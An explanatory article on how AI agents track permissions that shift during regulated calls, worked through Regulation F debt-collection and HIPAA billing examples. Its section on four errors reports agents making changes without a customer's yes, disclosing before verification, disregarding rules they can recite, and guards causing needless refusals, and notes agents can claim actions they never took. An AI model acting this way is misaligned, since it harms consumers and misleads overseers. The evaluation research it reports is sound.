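# How AI agents track changing permissions in regulated conversations

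## What it means for a permission to change during a conversation

In a regulated conversation, the law limits what one party may say, ask or do, and those limits depend on facts that come out as people talk. Debt collectors, health insurers and banks routinely hold such conversations. Some of them now give part of the work to software agents built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue a conversation. Whether a person or a program is speaking, a sentence that the law required a minute ago may be unlawful now.

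For example, an agent calls Ana Ruiz on behalf of a US debt collector. The agent gives its name and asks for her. A man replies, "She's not in, I'm her brother." The agent says it is confirming her contact details and asks for her home number. He gives one and asks which company the agent works for.

His first answer determines almost everything the agent may say. If Ruiz had picked up, Regulation F, the US rules for debt collectors, would have required the agent to tell her that it was attempting to collect a debt and would use whatever it learned for that purpose (eCFR, *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection* and the sections around it). Telling her brother the same thing is unlawful. The agent may ask him for her home address, her home phone number and her place of work. It may name its employer only if he expressly asks, according to *§ 1006.10 Acquisition of location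 information* on the website of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issued the regulation. If he had said he was her husband, the agent could have discussed the debt with him, because Regulation F counts a spouse as the consumer.

### A small model

Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with duty and permission, has exact definitions for "must", "may" and "must not". The traditional scheme, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), defines permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. An act p is prohibited when it is obligatory not to do it, written O(not p), and permitted when O(not p) does not hold. Under this scheme, the agent may do whatever it must do, and every act is exactly one of obligatory, prohibited or optional.

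That division holds only if obligations never conflict, and a phone call can call that assumption into question. If Ruiz and her brother are on speakerphone together, the agent seems to owe her a disclosure that he must not hear. The agent can avoid breaking either rule, for example by asking her to take the call alone.

The permission state at a given turn is this sorting into must, may and must not, applied to everything the agent could say or do next, given the facts established so far. A trigger is a fact or statement that changes the sorting. The brother's answer is a trigger because it makes him a third party: a person on the line who is neither the debtor nor someone the rule treats as the debtor. Two equations describe the process:

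sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Pₜ = R(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the set of facts established by the end of turn t, and uₜ is what someone says at that turn. The update U adds, corrects or removes facts. The rules R map the facts to the permission state Pₜ. The rules stay the same throughout the call, so a permission can change only when the facts change.

The model has the same form as the account of conversation in David Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). In baseball, the score at any moment depends on the earlier score and what the players have done since, and correct play depends on the score. For example, a batter may walk to first base after four balls but not after three. Lewis argued that conversations also have a score. In one of his examples, one person has agreed to obey another, who can move the boundary between what that person may and may not do by speaking.

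Regulated calls differ from Lewis's picture in one respect, because Regulation F has nothing like what he called accommodation. He thought that the score of a conversation tends to adjust so that whatever people say counts as acceptable. For example, if someone mentions Fred's children and nobody objects, everyone then takes it that Fred has children. Lewis noted that baseball has no accommodation either. Under Regulation F, if the agent mentions Ruiz's debt to her brother, the disclosure is unlawful even if he responds as though he already knew about it. Ruiz can consent to the agent discussing the debt with him, but she has to give that consent directly to the collector, so her brother's assurance that she won't mind is not enough.

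The four turns of the call then look like this.

| Turn | What happens | Facts established | Must | May | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent gives its name and asks for Ruiz | Someone has answered; identity unknown | | Ask who is speaking | Mention the debt |
| 2 | A man says that she is out and that he is her brother | The speaker is a third party | State, if it goes on, that it is confirming or correcting her location information | Ask for her address, home number and workplace | Say that she owes a debt; name its employer unasked |
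| 3 | The agent explains itself and asks for her home number | The agent has made its one location enquiry to him | | Hear the answer; end the call | As at turn 2; also, in general, contact him again |
| 4 | He gives a number and asks which company is calling | He has expressly asked for the employer | Name its employer | End the call | Say that she owes a debt; in general, contact him again |

The first row is stricter than the text of Regulation F, which forbids disclosure to third parties but does not forbid disclosure before an identity check. However, an agent that has not confirmed who answered cannot tell whether a disclosure is lawful, so it has to withhold the information.

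An agent's action must be permitted at the turn in which the agent takes it. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-turn example from health insurance. A caller asks about a patient's coverage and copay, and the agent answers that the copay is 25 dollars after the deductible. Two turns later, after also reading out the patient's date of birth, the agent asks the caller to confirm identity. Even if the amount is correct and the caller turns out to be entitled to know it, the disclosure was still improper because the agent did not yet have permission when it spoke.

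*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library for controlling agents, puts the second equation into a form that a computer can enforce. The designer lists the possible states and actions and a table δ of transitions between states. The actions allowed in state s are those for which δ(s, a) has an entry. Sikaroudi also requires that some series of allowed actions lead from every state to an end, so that the agent never gets stuck with no lawful action. On a phone call, the agent can usually meet this requirement by saying goodbye.

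### How a permission changes

A permission opens when a new fact lifts a prohibition, as when the brother's question lifts the prohibition on giving the employer's name. It closes when a new fact triggers a prohibition. If Ruiz says that a lawyer represents her on this debt and gives the lawyer's name and address, the agent must generally stop talking to her about it. If she only asks the collector not to telephone, the agent can still write to her by post.

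A permission can also narrow to specific purposes. If a consumer writes that she refuses to pay, the collector may still contact her, but only to tell her that it is ending its efforts or to notify her of certain remedies that it or the creditor may use. Similarly, the agent may talk to the brother, but only to find her. A database that stores only a yes or no for each contact cannot represent these limits.

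Some permissions can be used only once. For example, the agent may generally approach the brother once. If a consumer has told a collector not to text her but then texts it herself, the collector may send one reply by text. The agent ends such a permission by using it, so the update U must take the agent's turns as input as well as the customer's.

Other permissions lapse with time, and then nobody has to do anything. Under the eCFR text, a person's consent to extra calls exempts them from the limits on call frequency for seven days. Unless the collector knows otherwise, any time after 9 p.m. where the consumer lives counts as inconvenient, so a conversation that starts lawfully at 8:55 can run into a prohibition while both parties are still talking. The update needs one more input, eₜ, for events outside the talk:

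sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, uₜ, eₜ)

Designers easily overlook this input. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, most systems have no way to detect when consent has expired, so the agent keeps treating the old permission as valid. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey touch on authority at all.

Research on ordinary instructions has produced a similar list. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) classifies an instruction to a language model as active, superseded, revoked, expired, dormant until some condition holds, or overridden by a higher authority. Yang distinguishes revocation from a "just this once" exception, after which the old instruction applies again. Yang also distinguishes it from low priority, because a low-priority instruction still counts when nothing competes with it, while a revoked one should have no effect at all. Both distinctions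 matter for legal consent. But Yang's users make and revoke the rules themselves, whereas a debtor changes only the facts to which fixed rules apply. The scheme also has no status for a permission that a single use exhausts. The closest is an instruction that lasts for a set number of turns.

### What people said and what the agent should have known

Some rules depend on what a person says or writes. The brother must expressly ask for the employer's name, and a consumer's demand that all contact cease must be in writing to have its full effect. A record of the communication is usually enough to establish whether the request or demand was made in the required form.

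Other rules depend on what the collector knows, and the standard varies. The rule about lawyers applies when the collector knows that the consumer has a lawyer and knows, or can readily find out, the lawyer's name and address. The rule about calls at work applies when the collector "knows or has reason to know" that the employer forbids them. The rule about inconvenient hours applies when the collector "knows or should know" that the hour is inconvenient.

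Suppose Ruiz mentions in passing that she works nights and sleeps until three. Even though she hasn't asked for anything, a collector that calls her at ten the next morning would have a hard time arguing that it could not have known the time was inconvenient. The agent has to infer the restriction from what she said, and it will miss it if it listens only for requests. Knowledge may also come from outside the call, such as from a note a colleague left in the file last month, so eₜ has to include records as well as the clock.

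Lewis asked whether a baseball score is what the rules and the plays make it or what the scoreboard shows, and he declined to choose. Under a "should have known" rule, the agent's own record, like the scoreboard, clearly doesn't settle what is permitted, because the law holds the collector to the facts that a careful agent would have recorded.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as talk. The company instructs it through a system prompt, a text the model receives before the customer's first message. This prompt usually contains the policy, which is the set of written rules for the task. Everything the model can use at a given moment must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The model reads or changes records in another system by issuing a tool call, a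 structured request that ordinary software carries out, such as a request to cancel a booking.

In this basic arrangement, the model receives the conversation so far and produces the next sentence or tool call. No separate step computes sₜ, so any tracking of the facts happens inside the model. Designers who don't want to rely on this can add a guard, a separate check that blocks or corrects an action before it takes effect. The guard also needs the conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that identical tool calls can require opposite decisions after different histories: a booking is proper after the customer has confirmed it, but not before.

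A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and results in one conversation. A transcript, in the narrow sense, is only what the parties said. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, since an agent can say it has booked a flight when there is no reservation in the database.

Researchers mostly test agents with a simulated customer instead of real ones. The simulated customer is a second language model that follows instructions hidden from the agent. Sikaroudi used one to pressure an airline agent whose policy required an explicit yes before any change to a booking. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the simulated customer was instructed to tell it to "just do it and stop asking".

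### Four errors

An agent can go wrong in the update, in the rules it applies, or in what it does with the result.

The first error is to miss the trigger. The agent is told "I'm her brother" but carries on as if it were still talking to Ruiz, so every later judgement rests on a false belief about who is speaking. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) asked a model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, to write down before each answer which of the user's formatting rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. Its lists were entirely right 0.3 percent of the time, and it never recorded a withdrawal. Requiring an exact match is a harsh test, but the missing withdrawals show that the model failed to register triggers. The opposite error is to see a trigger where there is none. Under pressure from Sikaroudi's simulated customer, an agent running on gpt-4.1 made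 changes in 13 of 50 tasks without the customer saying yes. The agent may have taken "just do it" for consent, or it may have gone ahead without consent; the trace does not show which.

An agent may also record the trigger correctly but apply the wrong rule, for instance by noting that a brother has answered and then treating him as a spouse. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) comes close to measuring this error in a Thai debt collection agent. Before training, the model passed 97 to 100 percent of the checks whose right answer depended on the conversation, such as whether it had relayed what the caller said. It passed only 67 to 71 percent of the checks that depended on the written procedure, such as which tools to use. Tracking what the caller says seems easier for the model than following the procedure, although a failed procedure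 check does not show whether the model misread the procedure or disregarded it.

Disregard is a separate error in which the agent can state a rule when asked but acts against it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, isolated it by splitting a conversation into two branches at the same point. In one branch they asked the model to restate a standing rule, and in the other they gave it the next task. In 88.6 percent of the failures they observed, the model could restate the rule it had failed to follow. One weak model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, produced a large share of the failures, but without it the figure was still 84.4 percent. Varshney and Yadav also found a gap between stating rules and following them. After training, their model wrote down the correct state, including withdrawn rules, on 92 percent of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, yet it followed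 withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. Neither team tested legal duties, so the rates may not carry over to a collection call, but the results show that an agent that can recite its permissions won't necessarily keep to them.

Finally, an agent may refuse what is now allowed. The brother asks for the company's name, and the agent won't give it because it is still following the earlier prohibition. Yang uses the term "residue" for the continued effect of an instruction that no longer applies. A leftover prohibition can cause a needless refusal, and a leftover consent can cause an unlawful disclosure. Guards can also cause needless refusals. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an earlier guard that has access to the contents of a tool call but not to the conversation, on airline tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. On the 26 tasks where the agent should have acted,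 the number it completed in all four attempts fell from 13 to 5 with the guard. On the 24 tasks where it should have refused, its score rose from 23 to 24, so a test made up only of forbidden requests would have shown an improvement.

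## A debt collection call under Regulation F

To tell whether an agent has made one of these errors, we need to know what it should have done at each turn. For US debt collection, most of the answer is in Regulation F (12 CFR part 1006), which implements the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA). The rule applies to companies that collect debts owed to others, but generally not to a bank that collects its own loans in its own name. Much of what makes the rule hard for an agent is in the official interpretations that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has attached to it, which include many small worked examples.

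### The call turn by turn

This example adds facts to the earlier call to Ana Ruiz. The collector holds two of her debts, a credit card balance and a medical bill, and has never spoken to her. In the early evening of Tuesday, November 10, 2026, its agent calls her home landline about the card. Her brother answers, and this time she walks in while he is still on the phone. The paragraph numbers below follow the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, as of August 18, 2026.

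| Turn | What happens | Permission state afterwards | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man answers and says hello | May ask for Ruiz and ask who is speaking; must not mention a debt | § 1006.6(d)(1) |
| 2 | He says that he is her brother | Must say, if it goes on, that it is confirming or correcting her location information; may ask for that information; must not mention a debt or, unless he expressly asks, name its employer | §§ 1006.6(d)(2)(i), 1006.10 |
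| 3 | Ruiz takes the phone and confirms who she is | Must say that it is attempting to collect a debt and will use what it learns for that purpose; may discuss both debts | §§ 1006.6(d)(1)(i), 1006.18(e)(1) |
| 4 | "I can't take personal calls at work." | May go on, since she is at home; must not contact her at work | § 1006.6(b)(3) |
| 5 | She says that a lawyer represents her on the card debt and gives his name and address | Must not discuss the card debt with her; may discuss the medical bill | § 1006.6(b)(2) |
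| 6 | "Stop calling me." | Must not phone her about either debt; may write to her about the medical bill | § 1006.14(h)(1) |

At turn 1 the agent doesn't yet know who has answered, so it can't tell whether it may withhold its employer's name. Section 1006.14(g) requires a collector that telephones to meaningfully disclose who is calling, but a company's name can reveal that the call is about a debt. The exception for withholding the name applies only when the agent is asking someone other than the consumer for location information. For voicemail, the CFPB provides a fixed script called the limited-content message, which includes a business name that doesn't reveal the trade, a request to reply, the name of someone to contact and a phone number. A message that also says it comes from a debt collector doesn't qualify. Regulation F has no such script for a live call with someone who hasn't identified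 themselves, so the agent does best to ask who is speaking and wait for an answer.

The agent may ask the brother for Ruiz's location information, which doesn't include her mobile number, although an agent that asks for "the best number to reach her" will often get it. The agent may contact him again only if he asks it to, or if it reasonably believes that his first answer was wrong or incomplete and that he now has the correct information.

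Besides a spouse, § 1006.6(a) counts as the consumer the parent of a minor debtor, a legal guardian, the executor of a dead debtor's estate and a confirmed successor in interest, broadly someone who has taken over a mortgaged home. This definition applies only within § 1006.6; elsewhere in the regulation, "consumer" means the person who owes or allegedly owes the debt. On the face of the text, a husband may hear about the debt and may send the written demand that ends contact, but the collector's duty to make the turn 3 disclosure is owed to Ruiz. A system that stores one yes-or-no field for "is the consumer" will get some of these cases wrong. It will also be relying on the husband's word that he is married to Ruiz. Regulation F lists procedures that help protect a collector that emails or texts the wrong person by mistake, but it has no matching list for phone calls.

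When Ruiz takes the phone, the agent must give the disclosure because this is its first communication with her. The same would be true if she had called back after a voicemail. The collector must repeat the disclosure in its first written message, and in every later communication it must disclose that it is a debt collector. These disclosures must be in the language or languages used in the rest of the conversation. If Ruiz switches to Spanish halfway through and the agent follows, the switch triggers a duty to give the disclosure in Spanish too. Within five days of the agent talking to her about the debt, the collector must also send a validation notice, which sets out the details of the debt, unless the agent gave her that information during the call.

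Her remark about work needs no interpreting, because the CFPB uses almost the same sentence as its example of how a collector learns that an employer forbids collection calls at work. The agent may ask follow-up questions about the employer's limits. If the agent had reached her at work, it would have had to end the call once she said this.

If Ruiz says only "talk to my lawyer", the collector may not yet know enough for the rule about lawyers to apply, and the agent can ask which debt she means and who the lawyer is. Once she answers, the prohibition applies immediately, even if the discussion is unfinished. § 1006.10(b)(5) then also bars the agent from asking anyone except the lawyer, including her brother, for her location in connection with that debt. The prohibition lifts if the lawyer consents to direct contact or fails to respond within a reasonable time. Both would happen outside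 the conversation, so the agent can learn of them only from the collector's records.

### Inconvenient times and places

A consumer doesn't have to use the word "inconvenient" to put a time or place off limits. One official interpretation, reproduced beneath the rule in the eCFR, gives the example of a creditor's file with a note that the consumer "cannot be disturbed on Tuesdays and Thursdays" until the end of the year. The collector then must not contact her on those days. If the card issuer had passed on a similar note about Ruiz, merely placing the Tuesday call would have been unlawful.

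In a second example, a consumer answers the phone and says "I am busy" or "I cannot talk now". The collector asks when would be convenient, and she says weekdays, except from three to five. The collector asks about weekends, and she says no. The collector must then avoid calling between three and five on weekday afternoons and at any time on weekends. The CFPB draws this conclusion from the full exchange, so the example does not show what "I am busy" would have meant by itself. The weekend restriction exists because the collector asked, which creates an awkward incentive for an agent to ask fewer questions and so collect fewer restrictions. The "should know" standard limits what a collector can gain that way, and the records that Regulation F requires may make it hard for the collector to deny what the consumer said.

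If the agent learns during a call that the time is inconvenient, it may ask the consumer what time would be convenient ("When would suit you better?"), but it may not ask her to consent to continuing ("Could we just finish this now?"). The second question is unlawful even though both are ordinary and polite. An agent limited to approved sentences could be given only the lawful question, but it would still have to recognise when to ask it.

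Suppose Ruiz answers the lawful question with "no, it's fine, go on". On one reading, her consent comes too late, because it counts only if she gives it during a communication that doesn't already break the rules on times, places, lawyers or workplaces. On another reading, she has just told the collector that the time is no longer inconvenient, which she can do whenever she likes. The interpretations don't settle which reading is right, so ending the call is safer.

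Restrictions on place work differently from restrictions on time because only some media are tied to a place. If Ruiz tells the agent not to contact her at home, and it learns nothing more, it must stop both calls to her landline and letters to her address, though it can ask whether she meant to include letters. It may still call her mobile, which the CFPB treats as not tied to a place, unless it knows that she is at home. A call to her mobile can therefore become unlawful partway through if she says "I've just got in".

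The ordinary calling hours, 8 a.m. to 9 p.m., are in the consumer's local time, and the collector may not know where she is. If its information conflicts, it complies by calling at a time that is acceptable in every place she might be. For a consumer with an Eastern area code and a Pacific home address, that is 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time, ten hours instead of thirteen. If she mentions where she is, the permitted hours change.

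She can also reopen contact herself. If she gets in touch at a time or from a place she has ruled out, the collector may respond once, through the same medium. What counts as one response varies. The collector may send one email in reply to each email she sends during the barred hours. If she calls from a landline she has ruled out, the collector may talk to her on that call. If she visits the collector's website on a barred day, the collector may show her information about the debt there until she leaves. A chat window on the site probably counts as part of the visit, though the examples don't include one. After each response, the earlier restriction applies again without anyone restating it.

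A consumer who has a lawyer can do something similar. If Ruiz calls about the card debt after turn 5, her call counts as consent to that communication, and the agent may respond. The collector still knows she has a lawyer, so it must stop again after the response unless she or the lawyer tells it that he no longer represents her, or another exception applies. Because she called of her own accord and is talking freely about the debt, an agent could easily make the mistake of recording that the lawyer no longer represents her. It should instead record permission for that one communication and leave the entry about the lawyer unchanged.

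### "Stop calling" and a written demand

The CFPB gives "stop calling" as an example of a request under § 1006.14(h), the paragraph on communication media. The agent doesn't have to hang up immediately and may ask a follow-up question about which media she prefers, but it can't go back to discussing the medical bill.

A demand to cease communication under § 1006.6(c) goes further, and it has to be in writing. Electronic writing counts if it arrives through a channel in which the collector accepts messages from consumers. If a consumer types "Don't contact me about this again" into such a channel, the collector must end nearly all contact about that debt, whereas saying it aloud can have less effect. The demand takes effect when the collector receives it. In the CFPB's example, a consumer mails a letter on August 3 and it arrives on August 6, so the email the collector sends her on August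 4 is lawful.

If Ruiz says the same sentence aloud, § 1006.6(c) doesn't apply. Her words look like a request under § 1006.14(h) to avoid every medium, although the examples for that paragraph cover only phone calls and a particular email address or number. The agent can ask what she means. A collector that reads her request narrowly and keeps calling takes a risk, because a consumer's earlier statement that she didn't want further contact can count as evidence of harassment. It would also be a mistake to treat an opt-out from emails to one address, without other evidence, as a demand that all contact stop.

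These triggers differ in the debts they cover as well as in the contact they end.

| Trigger | Form | Debts covered | Contact that must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer represents her | Any, once the collector knows | The debt the lawyer handles | All direct contact with her, and location enquiries to others |
| Her employer forbids such calls | Any | All | Contact at her workplace |
| A time or place is inconvenient | Any, including hints | All | Everything at that time; for a place, the media tied to it |
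| "Stop calling" | Any | All | Telephone calls |
| Demand to cease communication | Writing | The debt in question | Everything, apart from a few final notices |

The order of turns 5 and 6 therefore matters less than an agent might assume. Once the agent has the lawyer's name, it may not contact her about the card debt in any medium, but it may still contact her about the medical bill in all of them. "Stop calling" rules out phone calls about both debts. For the card debt, this makes a difference only if the lawyer's involvement ends, because the ban on phone calls would remain. An agent that overwrites the first restriction with the second would wrongly conclude that it may now send her a letter about the card.

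### Counting calls

The number of calls matters too. Section 1006.14(b)(1) forbids a collector to call repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. Regulation F adds two presumptions, conclusions that hold unless someone proves otherwise. Let n be the number of calls that the collector has placed to one person about one debt in the seven days ending on day d, including any call that day. Let c be the date of their last phone conversation about that debt. A call on day d keeps the presumption that the collector complied if

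n ≤ 7 and d ≥ c + 7

If either condition fails, the presumption is that the collector broke the rule. When there has been no conversation, only the first condition applies.

Suppose that on November 10 Ruiz had discussed only the card with the agent and had not mentioned a lawyer or asked for anything. The day of the conversation counts as the first of the seven, so the period would run through Monday, November 16, and the collector could next call about the card on Tuesday, November 17. A second call on the evening of November 10 would fail the test. The medical bill has its own count, and since nobody discussed it, the collector could place up to seven unanswered calls about it that week. If Ruiz had brought up the medical bill herself, the conversation would have counted for both debts, and the collector would have had to wait until November 17 to call about either.

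She can also shorten the wait. If she says "call back on Thursday", the agent may call on November 12 without losing the presumption. Her consent ends once they have talked. Another call on Friday, November 13 would count again and would fall within seven days of Tuesday's conversation.

The call limit applies to each debt separately, which is one reason "seven calls a week" is a wrong summary of the rule. In an example in the CFPB's interpretations, a collector holding three of a consumer's debts places 21 unanswered calls in seven days, seven for each debt, and is still presumed to comply. As an exception, student loans that were serviced under a single account number when the collector obtained them count as one debt.

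A collector that stays within the seven-call limit can still violate the rule. A consumer can rebut the presumption of compliance by pointing to the pattern of calls, such as two unanswered calls within five minutes, or to what she told the collector earlier. The limit does not cover emails and texts, but the CFPB considers seven unanswered calls plus several unsolicited emails in the same week likely to amount to harassment. A collector can also defend a call that exceeds the limit. If a long conversation about a settlement drops just before the end, calling back immediately counts in the collector's favour. Calling about a "one-time only" discount does not if the collector could have offered the same discount for the rest of the month.

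Ordinary software can do the counting if someone records which debts each conversation covered and whether each call connected. A call that rings unanswered counts, but one that gets a busy signal doesn't. The record also has to allow for corrections. In another example, the collector calls a number on Monday and Wednesday, then learns on Thursday that it belongs to someone else and that the consumer doesn't answer calls there. Its count of calls to her that week then drops from two to zero.

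### Where the rule stood in late 2026

The Regulation F provisions discussed above have the same wording in the eCFR version of August 18, 2026 as in the official print edition of January 1, 2024.

The agency's priorities have changed much more. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* reports that the agency withdrew over a dozen final and proposed rules and nearly 70 guidance documents, closed numerous investigations, and dropped nearly twenty actions its previous leadership had filed. The official interpretations of Regulation F have a firmer legal basis than ordinary guidance because the CFPB adopted them through public notice and comment. They were still in the eCFR in July 2026.

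The CFPB's published agenda is a poor guide to what comes next. The agency released its fall 2025 agenda in July 2026, and it covered developments only up to January 13, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The law firm Venable (2026) found that the agenda strongly emphasizes reconsidering existing rules and proposes formal periodic reviews of CFPB regulations, which could eventually include Regulation F. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists early work on the meaning of unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, expected in November 2026. In a separate notice, *Defining Larger Participants of the Consumer Debt Collection Market* (2025), the CFPB asks whether to change the test for which collectors are large enough for it to supervise. A new test would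 change who supervises Ruiz's collector, but not what its agent may tell her brother. Even with less federal supervision, consumers could still sue collectors under the FDCPA.

### When the caller is a machine

The parts of Regulation F that govern this call have no separate rules for artificial voices. They bind the debt collector, which can be a company, so the company answers for what its agent says. But the drafters evidently had human callers in mind. On a location call, the collector must "identify himself or herself individually by name". A collector's employee may use an assumed name if they use it consistently, but an AI agent isn't an employee, and the regulation doesn't specify what name it should give. A limited-content voicemail must name at least one natural person whom the consumer can contact, so an agent can't leave only its own name. Section 1006.18(d) forbids any false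 representation to collect a debt, so a company would have trouble defending an agent that told Ruiz it was human.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 adds a condition that applies before the agent speaks. It generally forbids calls to a mobile phone that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the person has given prior express consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. That ruling carries weight, but the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial courts hearing civil cases under the Act are not bound by the FCC's reading of it.

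Consent to such calls is separate from consent under Regulation F. The FCC said in 2008 that a person who gives a creditor a mobile number in the transaction that leads to a debt has consented to such calls about that debt, including calls from a collector acting for the creditor. Under Regulation F, a collector that wants to call at an inconvenient time can't rely on consent given to the creditor. If Ruiz wrote her mobile number on the card application, the agent may be allowed to call her with an artificial voice, but not at ten at night.

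The agent's permissions can also depend on which state's law protects Ruiz, because Regulation F does not override state laws that give consumers greater protection. Colorado's Department of Law, for example, has adopted AI rules that expressly cover debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

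## A health-care call under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard

Most of the triggers in Ruiz's call opened or closed a whole subject or channel. For example, once the agent knew about her lawyer, it could not talk to her about the card debt. US health privacy law also limits how much an agent may disclose, so an agent allowed to discuss a patient's bill with someone can still break the law by telling them too much about it.

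The limits come from regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. One part, the Privacy Rule, applies to covered entities, which are health plans, most health-care providers, and the clearinghouses that convert claims data between formats. It also applies to business associates, the companies that handle health information for covered entities, which usually include a software firm that runs a hospital's phone agent. Protected health information is, roughly, information that identifies a person and concerns their health, their care or the payment for it.

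### The standard and its exceptions

45 CFR 164.502(b) requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit the protected health information they handle to "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose" (eCFR, July 2026). The duty applies when they use the information internally, disclose it outside the organisation, or request it from another covered entity. It does not apply when they question patients or relatives, so an agent may ask a caller for a date of birth without considering the standard.

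The minimum necessary standard has six exceptions, three of which come up in ordinary calls. An organisation doesn't have to limit information to the minimum necessary when disclosing it to a health-care provider for treatment, to the patient, or under an authorization the patient has signed. The other three exceptions rarely matter on the phone. They cover disclosures to HHS for enforcement, and uses and disclosures required by other law or by HIPAA's own rules.

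A disclosure made under a patient's authorization is exempt from the minimum necessary standard, but the authorization can still limit it. A valid authorization describes the information, identifies who may disclose it and who may receive it, states the purpose and gives an expiry date or event. An agent that finds one on file has to read it, because a form that covers an X-ray from March doesn't cover the rest of the chart. The patient can revoke the authorization at any time, but only in writing. If she says on the phone that her sister should no longer get her records, the authorization stays in effect. The agent can still stop sending them, because an authorization generally permits disclosure without requiring it.

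The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, but not uses. When a hospital's own doctor opens a chart, the hospital is using the information, so the doctor's access depends on the hospital's policy. HHS's guidance page *Minimum Necessary Requirement* notes that such a policy may give doctors and nurses access to the entire record as needed.

Section 164.514(d), in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, sets out how to comply with the minimum necessary standard. For routine disclosures, a covered entity can write a standard protocol that limits the information it shares. For all others, it must develop criteria and review each request individually. A question about a bill is routine, so a designer can turn the protocol into a fixed list of fields. When the caller asks about something the protocol doesn't cover, the agent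 needs to apply the criteria or pass the call to a person who can.

The organisation must also decide which categories of information each role needs and make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. For an agent, that limit first applies when it calls a tool. If a billing agent looks up a balance and the tool returns the full chart, the hospital has probably failed to limit access before the agent says anything. The regulation also forbids using, disclosing or requesting an entire medical record unless the organisation can specifically justify needing all of it.

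When another covered entity asks for information, the organisation may treat the request as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable in the circumstances. A hospital's agent could rely on this when an insurer's agent asks for records to process a claim. HHS adds that the organisation can always make its own determination instead.

### Why a list of permitted topics is not enough

A yes-or-no permission attaches to a topic and a person: the agent may discuss the bill with this caller, or it may not. The minimum necessary standard also depends on why the person needs the information. Let N(r, q) be the set of statements that recipient r needs for purpose q. Where the Privacy Rule allows a disclosure at all, the agent may make a set of statements X if

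X ⊆ N(r, q)

The elements are statements because the same event can be told in more or less detail. "She had a knee operation on September 14" and the surgeon's full report describe the same operation, but only the first helps someone check a bill.

If the purpose changes, N(r, q) changes too, even though the same person is still on the line and nobody has given or withdrawn consent. If several people are listening, each statement has to be acceptable for all of them:

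X ⊆ N(r₁, q₁) ∩ N(r₂, q₂) ∩ …

When the recipient falls under an exception, as the patient does, N is whatever that exception allows, which may be the whole record. The formula is stricter in one respect than HIPAA, which requires reasonable efforts. An organisation that took sensible precautions doesn't necessarily violate the standard whenever its agent says a little too much.

### The call turn by turn

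Robin Keller had a knee operation at a hospital on September 14, 2026. Her record also includes notes from an unrelated visit to a neurologist in August. In early December someone calls the hospital's billing line, and an AI agent answers.

| Turn | What happens | What the agent may disclose | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The caller asks why Robin Keller's bill is so high | Nothing about her; it may ask who is calling | § 164.514(h)(1) |
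| 2 | The caller gives her full name, date of birth and account number | The details of the bill, if it reasonably takes the caller for Robin | §§ 164.502(b)(2)(ii), 164.514(h)(1) |
| 3 | "Robin's my wife. I do the bills." | Nothing more until it has asked Robin, who is in the next room | § 164.510(b)(2) |
| 4 | Robin comes on the line, confirms who she is and says, "You can go over the bill with him." | To him: the charges, dates, billed services, insurance payments and balance | § 164.510(b)(1)(i) and (2)(i) |
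| 5 | He asks what the neurologist found in August | To him: nothing about it | §§ 164.502(b)(1), 164.510(b)(1)(i) |
| 6 | Robin says her knee is hot and swollen, and Dr. Shah, who treats it at another practice, joins the call | To Dr. Shah, once verified: whatever he needs for treatment, with no duty to trim it, but not while the husband can hear | §§ 164.502(b)(2)(i), 164.514(h)(1) |

At turn 2 the caller passes the check by answering three questions correctly. Section 164.514(h) requires the hospital to verify the identity and authority of someone it doesn't know, but it doesn't specify which questions to ask a member of the public. The correct answers show only that the caller knows Robin's details, and at turn 3 he reveals that he isn't Robin. An agent that has stored "verified: yes" is likely to carry on as before. It should instead have stored what the caller proved, so that it can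 withdraw the conclusion that he is Robin when he says who he is. If the agent read out the balance before turn 3, the hospital's compliance would depend on whether those three questions were an adequate check. In the copay example from Kulkarni and colleagues, the agent had not checked at all.

Regulation F counts a spouse as the consumer, but under HIPAA marriage alone doesn't put Robin's husband in her position. If he had legal authority to make health-care decisions for her, he would be her personal representative and would stand in her position for information relevant to that role. Even then, the hospital could decline to treat him as her representative if it reasonably believed that he had abused her or might endanger her, and judged that declining was in her interest. An agent that handles both kinds of call therefore can't use one rule for spouses.

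The hospital doesn't have to verify that he is her husband. The identity check in § 164.514(h) doesn't apply to disclosures under § 164.510, which covers family members and others involved in a patient's care. The disclosure depends on Robin's agreement, so the agent has to be reasonably sure that the second voice is hers. Her date of birth and account number no longer help, because her husband has just recited them. A code sent to the mobile number in her file would be better evidence, though the regulation doesn't require one.

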